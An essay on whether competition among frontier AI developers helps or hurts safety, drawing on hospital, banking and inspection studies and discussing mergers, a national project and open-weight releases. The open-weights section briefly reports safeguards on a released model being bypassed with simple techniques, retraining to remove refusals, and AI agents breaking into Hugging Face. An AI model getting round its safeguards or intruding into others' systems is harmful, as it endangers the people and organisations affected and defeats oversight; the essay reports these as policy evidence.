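Suppose a treatment costs $65 before any spending on quality, the quality elasticity is 0.4 and the price elasticity is 4. The hospital charges $100 and spends 10% of it, or $10, on quality. A rival then opens nearby, which raises the quality elasticity to 0.6 and the price elasticity to 8. If the hospital is free to set its price, it cuts it to about $81 and spends only about $6 on quality. If a regulator keeps the price at $100, the hospital can win patients only by being better, and it spends about $13. (All these numbers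 are invented.)

Kessler and McClellan (2000), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied older heart-attack patients between 1985 and 1994. Medicare paid for their care at fixed prices. In 1991, patients in the most concentrated hospital markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated ones. For the 1980s, the study found no clear overall benefit from competition. A good hospital can make its own market look concentrated by attracting more patients, which would hide the benefit of competition. Kessler and McClellan avoided this problem by predicting each hospital's share from where patients lived, but their method cannot rule out other differences between places with many hospitals and places with few.

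England provides a cleaner test. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose their hospital, while the government fixed the price of each treatment. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, compared changes at hospitals with many neighbours to changes at hospitals with few. Deaths after heart attacks fell more where patients had more choice, by about 3% for each 10% reduction in the HHI, and costs did not rise. Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to the nearest suitable hospital, so most of these patients did not choose where they were treated. Crediting competition for the fall in deaths therefore assumes that hospitals improved their care generally to attract other patients, and something else might have improved heart care in cities at the same time.

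England had tried competition with negotiated prices in the 1990s. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that hospitals with more competitors had shorter waiting times but more deaths after heart attacks. The health authorities that bought the care could see waiting times, but nobody published death rates, so hospitals apparently shortened waits at the expense of quality that buyers could not see.

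A fixed price also has to be high enough. Gowrisankaran and Town (2003) studied hospitals in southern California and found that competition for Medicare patients was associated with more deaths, while competition for patients of private health plans was associated with fewer. They suggest that Medicare patients brought hospitals too little profit to be worth attracting.

Hospital mergers have affected quality of care less than either side of the debate over concentration might expect. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu et al., 2020) compared 246 American hospitals that changed owners with 1,986 that did not. Patients' ratings of their experience got somewhat worse at the hospitals that changed owners, equivalent to a typical hospital falling from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Death and readmission rates did not clearly change. But many mergers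 join hospitals in different towns, so the average is weak evidence about mergers between neighbours.

Frontier AI is more like the generic drug market, or English hospitals in the 1990s, than English hospitals after 2006. Developers set their own prices, and customers can judge a model's speed and ability much more easily than its safety.

### Banks with something to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks more likely to fail. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, blamed competition for part of the rise in American bank failures in the 1980s. Laws had limited where banks could open branches, which protected local banks from rivals and made a banking licence valuable. As states relaxed these laws, banks had less future profit to lose if they failed.

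Suppose a bank with almost no money of its own and government-insured deposits can make a gamble that earns it $10 million half the time and bankrupts it the other half. The expected gain is $5 million, and the expected cost is half the value of the bank's future profits, so the bank refuses only if those profits are worth more than $10 million. The logic is the same as in Klein and Leffler's theory of honest firms, except that deposit insurance also removes the depositors' reason to leave.

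Keeley's data on large American banks from 1970 to 1986 fit the theory. Banks that investors valued highly relative to their assets held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. But investors also value banks for good management, so market power may not explain all of the difference.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that this ignores borrowers. In their model, banks with few rivals charge more for loans. A business that owes more interest keeps less of the profit from a modest success, so it chooses riskier projects and more loans fail. The paper does not test this against data. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) later pointed out that higher interest from borrowers who repay also helps a bank absorb losses. In their model, a bank's risk of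 failure can be lowest at a moderate level of competition.

The best-known international comparison is *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* by Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), which covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries where the three largest banks held more of the assets had fewer banking crises. Countries that put fewer restrictions on new banks and on what banks could do also had fewer crises. These results are compatible because a market can have a few large banks that still face the threat of new competitors. But the study includes only a few dozen crises, and its data end a decade before the crisis of 2008, in which very large banks were central.

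Large banks have an extra reason to take risks because governments may be afraid to let them fail. In 1984 the US government rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and a senior regulator told Congress that the 11 largest banks were too big to fail. If lenders expect a rescue, they charge the bank less interest and watch it less closely. Concentration can then make failures rarer but bailouts larger. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest international banks to hold extra capital, with larger amounts for banks whose failure would do more damage.

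Small banks have sometimes been less safe than large ones. About 9,000 American banks failed in the early 1930s, when many had a single office and depended on the local economy. Canada had about ten banks with branches across the country, and none failed. That comparison favours concentration, but mainly because a national bank could offset losses in one region with profits in another. An AI developer that runs one model everywhere does not get this protection from its size.

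### Inspectors who compete for customers

Competition has made some inspectors worse at their job. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and the state caps what they can charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Some areas have cleaner cars, so the researchers adjusted for differences between vehicles. Dishonest garages might still cluster in some places for reasons other than competition.

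Capped prices helped in English hospitals but not in vehicle inspections, because garages that cannot compete on price compete on what drivers want, which is to pass.

Credit ratings are similar because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew from the late 1990s. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared American industries where Fitch gained more business with those where it gained less. Where Fitch gained more, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no such link after accounting for other differences between industries, so the evidence on ratings is weaker than the evidence on car tests.

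An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made pollution auditors more honest by changing how they were chosen, paid and checked. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a system in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show which one mattered most.

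If AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as the White House accord appears to allow, having more auditors could make it easier to find a lenient one. Having several auditors would be more useful if a public body assigned them, paid them from a fund that all developers contributed to, and rechecked some of their work.

### The industries compared

The last column gives the most plausible explanation for each result, although few of these studies could isolate it.

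| Industry | What changed | What happened to safety | Condition that best explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Free competition on fares from 1978 | Accident rate kept falling | The FAA still regulated safety |
| Large airliners | Airbus launched a more efficient rival to the 737 in 2010 | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people | Customers could not see the flaw, and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing |
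| US nuclear plants | Independent companies bought almost half of the reactors | Safety measures improved | Shutdowns cost the new owners revenue, and the regulator stayed strict |
| Japanese nuclear plants | No change: regional monopolies throughout | Three reactors melted down in 2011 | The regulator was too close to the industry |
| Generic drugs | A 1984 law made it easier to sell copies | More serious recalls where competition was stronger | Buyers could see prices but not manufacturing quality |
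| IV fluids | A flood stopped production at one factory in 2024 | National shortage for months | Other factories had little spare capacity |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Competition with negotiated prices | Shorter waits but more heart-attack deaths | Buyers could see waiting times but not death rates |
| English hospitals, from 2006 | Competition with fixed prices | Fewer heart-attack deaths | Hospitals could attract patients only through quality |
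| US hospital mergers | 246 hospitals changed owners | Worse patient experience, no clear change in deaths | Unclear, since many mergers may have removed little competition |
| US banks | States relaxed limits on branches | Banks with less market power took more risk | Banks had less future profit to lose, and insured depositors did not leave |
| Banks in 69 countries | No single change: a comparison of countries | Fewer crises where banking was more concentrated | Disputed, possibly higher profits and more diverse loans |
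| Vehicle emission tests | More garages competed nearby | More cars passed | Customers wanted leniency |
| Credit ratings | Fitch took business from two older agencies | Higher and less accurate ratings, though later work disputes this | The companies being rated chose and paid the agencies |

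## What follows for mergers, break-ups and a single national project?

In other industries, the effect of a merger or a new rival depended largely on what customers could see and how strict the regulator was. That record doesn't show whether AI developers should merge, so people's views tend to depend on which danger they fear most.

Suppose OpenAI offered to buy Anthropic. Someone who fears racing might allow it, since going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario from 75% to 53%. Someone who fears concentrated power would want to block it, because only Google would remain as a close rival. Someone who fears correlated failure would also object, though less strongly if the merged company kept both models and both alignment teams.

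### Rivals and suppliers

Horizontal mergers join rivals, and vertical mergers join a company with its supplier or customer. Antitrust law usually treats horizontal mergers as the greater concern, which makes sense when faster progress is good. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that this ranking should be reversed when progress could cause a catastrophe, because horizontal mergers then help by easing the race, while vertical mergers do harm by letting one company act alone.

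AI Impacts imagines an industry in which one company makes the chips, another writes the operating systems, a third collects the data, a fourth trains the models and a fifth adapts them for customers. None has a rival, so each could slow AI down by withholding its product, although probably none could stop it completely. If each company independently has a 20% chance of being willing to withhold its product (an invented figure), there is a 67% chance that at least one is willing. If one company did all five jobs, the chance would be only 20%.

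Two separate monopolies in a supply chain also tend to sell less than one merged firm. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of an AI service at price P, and running costs are zero. A monopolist that makes both the chips and the service charges 50 and sells 50 units. If the chipmaker is a separate monopolist, it charges the developer 50 per unit, the developer adds its own markup and charges 75, and customers buy only 25 units. Antitrust lawyers usually count the merged firm's lower price as a benefit of a vertical merger, but someone who wants AI to spread slowly would see it as a drawback.

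The argument depends on suppliers being willing to slow down their own customers. Nvidia comes closest to being such a bottleneck, but it sells more chips when developers race. Its finance chief said in August that it had also invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs (Fortune, 2026). A supplier that could halt AI for safety could also use that power for its own ends.

Narechania and Sitaraman, the legal scholars who consider the industry too concentrated, also want to separate its layers, but for the opposite reason. They want to stop a company that controls one layer from using it to dominate the next. They would also create public alternatives and require suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms. Google would be the clearest target, since it designs chips, rents out computers, trains Gemini and owns part of Anthropic.

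People who fear racing and people who fear concentrated power could therefore agree on separating the layers. If Google had to sell its cloud business, the number of frontier developers would not change, so the race models give little reason to object. But splitting a developer in two would divide the same chips and researchers among more firms, which makes the race worse in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Either kind of break-up would also be slow. The Justice Department sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company did not split up until 1984.

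### Acting early or waiting

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) argues that AI markets should stay easy for new companies to enter. Otherwise, he warns, a few developers might produce nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses, which he calls a "digital monoculture". He wants more competition between suppliers of computing power, fairer conditions for companies that build models and applications, and open channels for distributing AI products. He thinks waiting too long to act could entrench the largest companies.

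Corrigan's example is AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, which invented the answering machine but kept it off the market for fear it would hurt the telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents without charge, and the number of later inventions in other fields that built on this technology rose by 15%.

This example shows that a monopolist can hold back a technology, as someone who fears racing would want. But AT&T held back inventions because they threatened its profits, not because they threatened the public. Corrigan's main argument is that competition speeds up innovation, at least until it becomes so intense that firms can no longer afford research. For someone who fears a race to dangerous capabilities, faster innovation is a reason to want less competition.

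Others, such as ICLE, consider intervention premature because prices are falling and the leading developer keeps changing. That is a good argument against breaking up a developer now, but a weaker one against blocking mergers, because a merger is hard to undo if the market later becomes less competitive.

### How merger review treats safety

The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must report large deals to the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Officials ask whether the merger would raise prices, lower quality or slow innovation. Safety can count as part of quality if customers care about it, but officials have no settled way to count a lower risk to everyone else.

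If OpenAI and Anthropic had 40% and 25% of the market, their merger would raise the HHI by 2,000 points (2 × 40 × 25). The federal agencies' 2023 guidelines presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. Arguing that they would develop AI more slowly and carefully together would strengthen the case against the two companies, because slower innovation is one of the harms that officials look for. In United States v. Philadelphia National Bank (1963), the Supreme Court refused to excuse an anticompetitive merger "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

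The companies could also promise better safety research. Officials can count this in the merger's favor if the companies can prove the benefit, customers would share in it and it requires the merger. The last condition is hard to meet because two companies can do safety research together without merging.

Merger law is most likely to block the mergers that would do most to reduce racing. In the 2013 race model with public capabilities, a merger of the two leaders usually helps safety, while a merger of the fourth and fifth teams hurts it if the merger lets them catch up. But if those two teams have 5% and 3% of the market, their merger adds only 30 points to the HHI, the standard index of market concentration, so it is less likely to be blocked.

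Congress could change the legal test for AI mergers, as it did for bank mergers. Regulators may approve an anticompetitive bank merger if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. But officials can misjudge such benefits. In 2008 the British government let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing rival, to protect financial stability, despite the competition authority's concerns. HBOS's losses then helped push Lloyds into a government rescue of its own.

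### Nvidia and SpaceX go shopping

SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding assistant, for $60 billion. Cursor competed with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools but relied heavily on their models, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The deal took effect on 14 August, the day after SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) was published. US agencies can challenge a merger after it closes.

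SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor was meant to help xAI catch up with the leading AI developers. xAI had few business customers, while Cursor had many programmers as customers and gained access to SpaceX's chips, as Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor* reports. An antitrust lawyer could welcome a stronger challenger to Anthropic and OpenAI, but someone who fears an AI race would see another company nearing the frontier. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, two of the companies it is trying to overtake.

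Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, announced in September, is still under review. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, and it promises to keep the platform open to rival chips, clouds and models. The Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to sources cited in an October Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials are also examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals. These inquiries may not lead to a lawsuit, and none of the reported questions is about safety.

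Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that Nvidia's planned purchase of the company will spread power, because too much of it now lies with companies that sell access to closed models (Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*). Nvidia's money could help open models compete, but the company that sells most AI chips would also own the main place to find those models. Jensen Huang, who made Nvidia's promise of openness, resigned as chief executive in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that the deal should still close in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department could ask Nvidia to make the promise binding as a condition of approval.

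Companies can also gain influence without a full merger, so a policy that covered only mergers would miss much of this influence. In December 2025, Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its engineers. The British competition authority found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six large technology companies (Kirkwood, 2025, *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*).

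### One project for the whole country

A single national project would be the largest possible horizontal merger. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Forethought doubts that merging all Western developers into one project would reduce racing as much as it seems. Teams inside the project might still compete. Without a merger, the government could regulate the companies, and competition would give them some reason to publish safety research. The merger should therefore be compared with several regulated companies rather than an uncontrolled race.

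Pooling the companies' chips could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China, depending on how China responds. A longer lead would leave more time to slow down later. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and pooling makes its progress 30% faster. If China's pace didn't change, after two years the lead would be about 14 months of progress at the old pace. If China responded by also going 30% faster, the lead would stay at seven months, and if China went 50% faster, it would shrink to about two.

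Forethought adds that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and that China might try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. Even with a large lead, the project might not pause. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it hard to explain why it should stop.

Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The government could limit that power by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by restricting the project's right to make money or lobby. But a government can drop such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

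Forethought stresses that a well-designed project could still be better than badly regulated companies. It also rejects the claim that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If AGI earned $300 billion and cost $100 billion to train, two projects could split the revenue and each still make a profit. (The true threshold is higher, because price competition between the two would reduce total revenue.)

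The best argument for centralising is that a single project with a long lead could pause development for a year without asking any domestic rival to agree. It could do so between human-level AI and systems far beyond it, when safety work may be most valuable. Several companies might race through that period if the government could not regulate them quickly enough. If losing control of AI is likely and permanent, the pause could be worth a higher risk of dictatorship.

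This argument assumes that the project's leaders would use their lead to stop. By late 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The case is not a close parallel, because the United States was still at war with Japan, but it does show that a project can continue after its original rival stops being a threat.

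### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised something like a voluntary merger near the end of the race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

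A credible promise of this kind could calm a race by making it less bad to lose. In the 2013 race model, a team with a lead of 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3 if both teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but 0.6 if they consider it half as bad. But OpenAI would have decided for itself which rivals were safety-conscious, and the clause applied only if a rival was ahead, so three evenly matched developers would probably not have triggered it.

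The promise no longer seems to guide the company. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that do not include it, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, OpenAI says only that it may sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said that these principles guide its work. In late April the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still used the Charter for the company's definition of AGI, and OpenAI does not seem to have formally withdrawn it, but rivals would be unwise to rely on the clause.

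### Keeping several developers

A common rule on how fast developers can advance AI capabilities would provide much of what people want from a merger without putting one board in charge. Forethought suggests requiring developers to get approval from a central body before they train a significantly more capable model. On 30 November OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require developers to prove their safeguards adequate before a model crossed a set level of capability. OpenAI doesn't want careful companies to be at a competitive disadvantage, but it has not said who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

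Any such rule needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four, and lower is better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

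Developers could also share evaluators. In November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its systems from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If the same four organisations worked at every frontier developer, they could compare safeguards and notice when one company fell behind.

A merger would also let developers do safety research jointly instead of repeating each other's work. But in Gan's scenario, labs that do more safety research also speed up their capability research, so joint research would work best with a rule on speed.

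Governments could try these measures first and merge the developers later if the measures failed, whereas splitting up a merged developer might take years. But takeoff lasts only 18 months in Gan's three-lab scenario. A government that wanted to keep a single project as a last resort would have to design it, including the limits on its power, before it knew whether the other measures had worked.

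## What follows for releasing model weights?

People who fear concentration often favour open weights, because a release spreads AI without breaking up a company or blocking a merger. Most releases are less open than open-source software, since the developer usually withholds the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source.

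### What a release does to the market

Open weights make it much cheaper to start an AI company. A start-up that wants to sell a legal assistant can download a model and train it further on legal documents for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. But it still needs another company to train the next model. Releasing weights therefore brings many companies into the AI market, but few of them join the race to build frontier models. It does give aspiring frontier developers a better starting point.

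Releasing model weights also cuts the leaders' profit margins. Any cloud company can run the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the running cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model costs $2 per task to run and sells for $10. If an open model then does the task for $2, and customers think the closed model is worth $4 more, the closed model's developer can charge at most $6, and its margin falls from $8 to $4.

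The bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. But NDTV's opinion article *The Great AI Rift* says large companies' use of open models has reportedly fallen, because these companies pay extra for support and the best performance.

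Thinner margins have mixed effects on safety. They leave a closed developer with less money for a race, but also with less for safety research and less future profit to lose if it betrays its customers' trust. Open followers also give the leader more reason to race, because it keeps the remaining $4 in the example only while its model is better than theirs.

Releasing weights also gives capable models to people whom no regulator supervises. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut down accounts (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article). Nobody can screen requests to a downloaded copy or shut off access to it in this way, and no agency could inspect every home or office that has one.

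A developer cannot take back model weights once it has released them. Websites that host models can delete them, which stops many casual users, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but people who kept copies can go on using and sharing them. The developer also cannot make people who downloaded the model install a fix for a flaw, whereas it can fix a closed model for every customer at once.

### If every lab published everything

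Gan finds that openness could in principle calm the race completely. If every lab published each capability finding as soon as it made one, all the labs would share one frontier, which would advance at a speed set by their average research share.

One of N labs now considers doing enough extra research to arrive a month sooner if it worked alone. Because it moves only the average, every lab arrives 1/N of a month sooner. The lab gains r/N from earlier profits, where r is its monthly discount rate. It gains nothing in the contest for the prize, since its rivals arrive at the same moment. The extra research adds V/N to the industry's hazard, where V is the hazard the industry would add if every lab arrived a month sooner. The lab stops speeding up when the two are equal:

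**V/N = r/N, so V = r**

That is the same hurdle as under a common rule, so in the three-lab scenario the probability of catastrophe again falls from 75% to 6%. Removing only the contest would leave the hazard externality in place, so the probability would fall only to 12%.

However, Gan's labs publish their methods, while an open-weight release publishes a finished model. Releasing weights helps rivals catch up but doesn't put every lab at the same frontier. Each lab would also gain by hiding its best finding, so someone would have to enforce publication, which could be as hard as enforcing a limit on development speed.

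Gan acknowledges that publishing after a delay brings back part of the contest. It could bring back most of it, because rivals gain nothing from a discovery published after four months if they would have made it themselves by then. A delay still limits how far ahead one lab can get. With Gan's numbers, a lab four months ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 40% of the time, compared with 55% for a lab a year ahead.

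A foreign lab could undermine the arrangement by reading everything the other labs publish without publishing its own work. It would never be behind, and any discovery of its own would put it ahead, so the domestic labs would have a reason to speed up again. Gan notes that publishing only among domestic labs would require limiting foreign access.

A domestic lab that doesn't believe in the danger could do much the same damage. If one of three labs kept half its computing power in capability research and the other two stopped such research, the average share would be about 17%. Judging by Gan's results for slightly slower and faster races, the probability of catastrophe would be between 53% and 66%.

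The hazard in Gan's model is misaligned AI, so misuse is a separate problem. Suppose publication also gave outsiders a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure). If publication slowed the labs as in the ideal case, the total risk would be about 15%, far below 75%. If it came too late to slow anyone, the total would rise from 75% to about 78%. Gan's result is therefore a good argument for labs to share capability findings with each other at once, but it gives little support for putting a months-old model on the internet.

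### How long can a leader pause?

The best open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four months. If they keep their pace, they will catch a leader that stops after about four months, and a leader that only slows down will have longer. With a lead of L months and a new speed of s times the old one, the leader has L/(1 − s) months before the followers draw level. A four-month lead therefore lasts eight months at half speed and sixteen months at three-quarters speed.

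The leader could stay paused after that, but it could no longer charge extra for having a better model. If the follower released its weights, everyone would also gain access to any dangerous ability the leader had been holding back.

In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research lowers the hazard at every later stage by about 8%. Four months lower it by 29%, and a year lowers it by 64%. The net benefit is smaller, because existing models remain dangerous during the pause. A leader that resumes as soon as rivals catch up, after four months, therefore gets less than half of what a year's pause would achieve.

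The follower limits how long a pause can last because it is close behind, and it would do so whether or not it released its weights. Openness matters when a leader publishes its own weights or methods, because that shortens its lead. The four-month limit applies mainly when the leading companies pause together. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would probably catch up much sooner.

The real limit on a pause could be longer when followers depend on the leader's models. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, tighter defences against copying would allow longer pauses.

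### What open models have done so far

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who can only query a model cannot study its internal computations or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. According to a study cited by NDTV, 44% of this year's research papers that used a single family of models used open ones, though this figure covers AI research in general, not just safety research.

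Researchers have also found better ways to protect released models. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, although it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reported that even versions retrained for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

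Defenders use open models too, and restrictions meant to keep attackers from using closed models can also stop defenders from using them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it had no access to closed models that were capable enough, Philip Rathle of the database company Neo4j told Cybernews.

But safeguards on released models are weak. People can retrain a model to comply with harmful requests, or remove the parts that make it refuse. Some models' safeguards can be bypassed with even less effort. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

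GLM-5.3 is also good at hacking. It built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so the public got a model with similar ability less than five months later.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so government tests are a useful check. The US testing centre CAISI examined an earlier Z.ai model, released in June, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. In September it ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

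The British government's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of six to seven months suggests the gap may not have kept shrinking.

None of these tests measures how much harm a release causes. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, according to whom nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. That counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attackers rarely say which model they used.

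### Where developers and governments stand

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Many signatories stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models. NDTV points out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little and hurts rivals that charge for theirs.

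Meta has changed its approach to releasing weights more than once. It kept its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed in April, then released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August and promised to release Spark's too. In an essay published with Glimmer, Zuckerberg argued that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself dangerous. The French developer Mistral, which also signed the letter, accused some incumbents of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors" in a statement quoted by The Indian Express.

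Chinese developers have released many of the strongest open models, usually at low prices, but they sometimes delay releasing the weights. Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to do safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

OpenAI's position is less clear. It offers some open-weight models but keeps its best ones closed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning officials about powerful open models in July. Days later, OpenAI and Google signed the open letter but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately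 lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

Amodei says Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences could take years. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

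The US government has done the opposite. In August the White House told companies that its voluntary review of advanced models would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the same exemption for open models. Some officials had considered restrictions, and the White House reportedly preferred banning particular Chinese models to a general ban. The review therefore covers models that their developers can still withdraw but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. One practical reason may be that a voluntary American programme has little influence over Chinese companies.

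### The same fear, opposite conclusions

People who fear concentrated power do not always favour releasing model weights. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Amodei also fears concentrated power. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people, but he still supports tests that could keep some models closed.

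Someone who fears coups could oppose release altogether. If a capable model is free to download and its refusals are easy to remove, a ruler can build an obedient AI army without finding a developer willing to sell one. The ruler's opponents could download the model too, but they would probably have far fewer chips and so gain less power from it. A government with 100,000 chips can run 10,000 times as many copies as a group with ten.

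Others fear government more than the companies. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models currently pose a risk to innovation and liberty that is greater than the risk from the models' security problems. People who fear racing are also split. They could support openness because of Gan's result, or oppose it because a leader with close competitors can't pause for as long.

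### Between open and closed

Developers can give people more access in steps. The usual steps are a chatbot, a connection for other software, permission to retrain the model on the developer's computers, and finally the weights. They can also start with a small group of users. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. (Finding a flaw does not fix it, so a head start helps only if somebody has time to write and install the repair.)

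The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 in June with "a small group of trusted partners", at the White House's request. OpenAI said it did not want such restrictions to become permanent. Staged release lets a company or a government choose who gets access, and Konwinski objects to a "permissioned frontier" for this reason. Developers could partly address this objection by letting independent researchers study the full weights on the developers' own computers.

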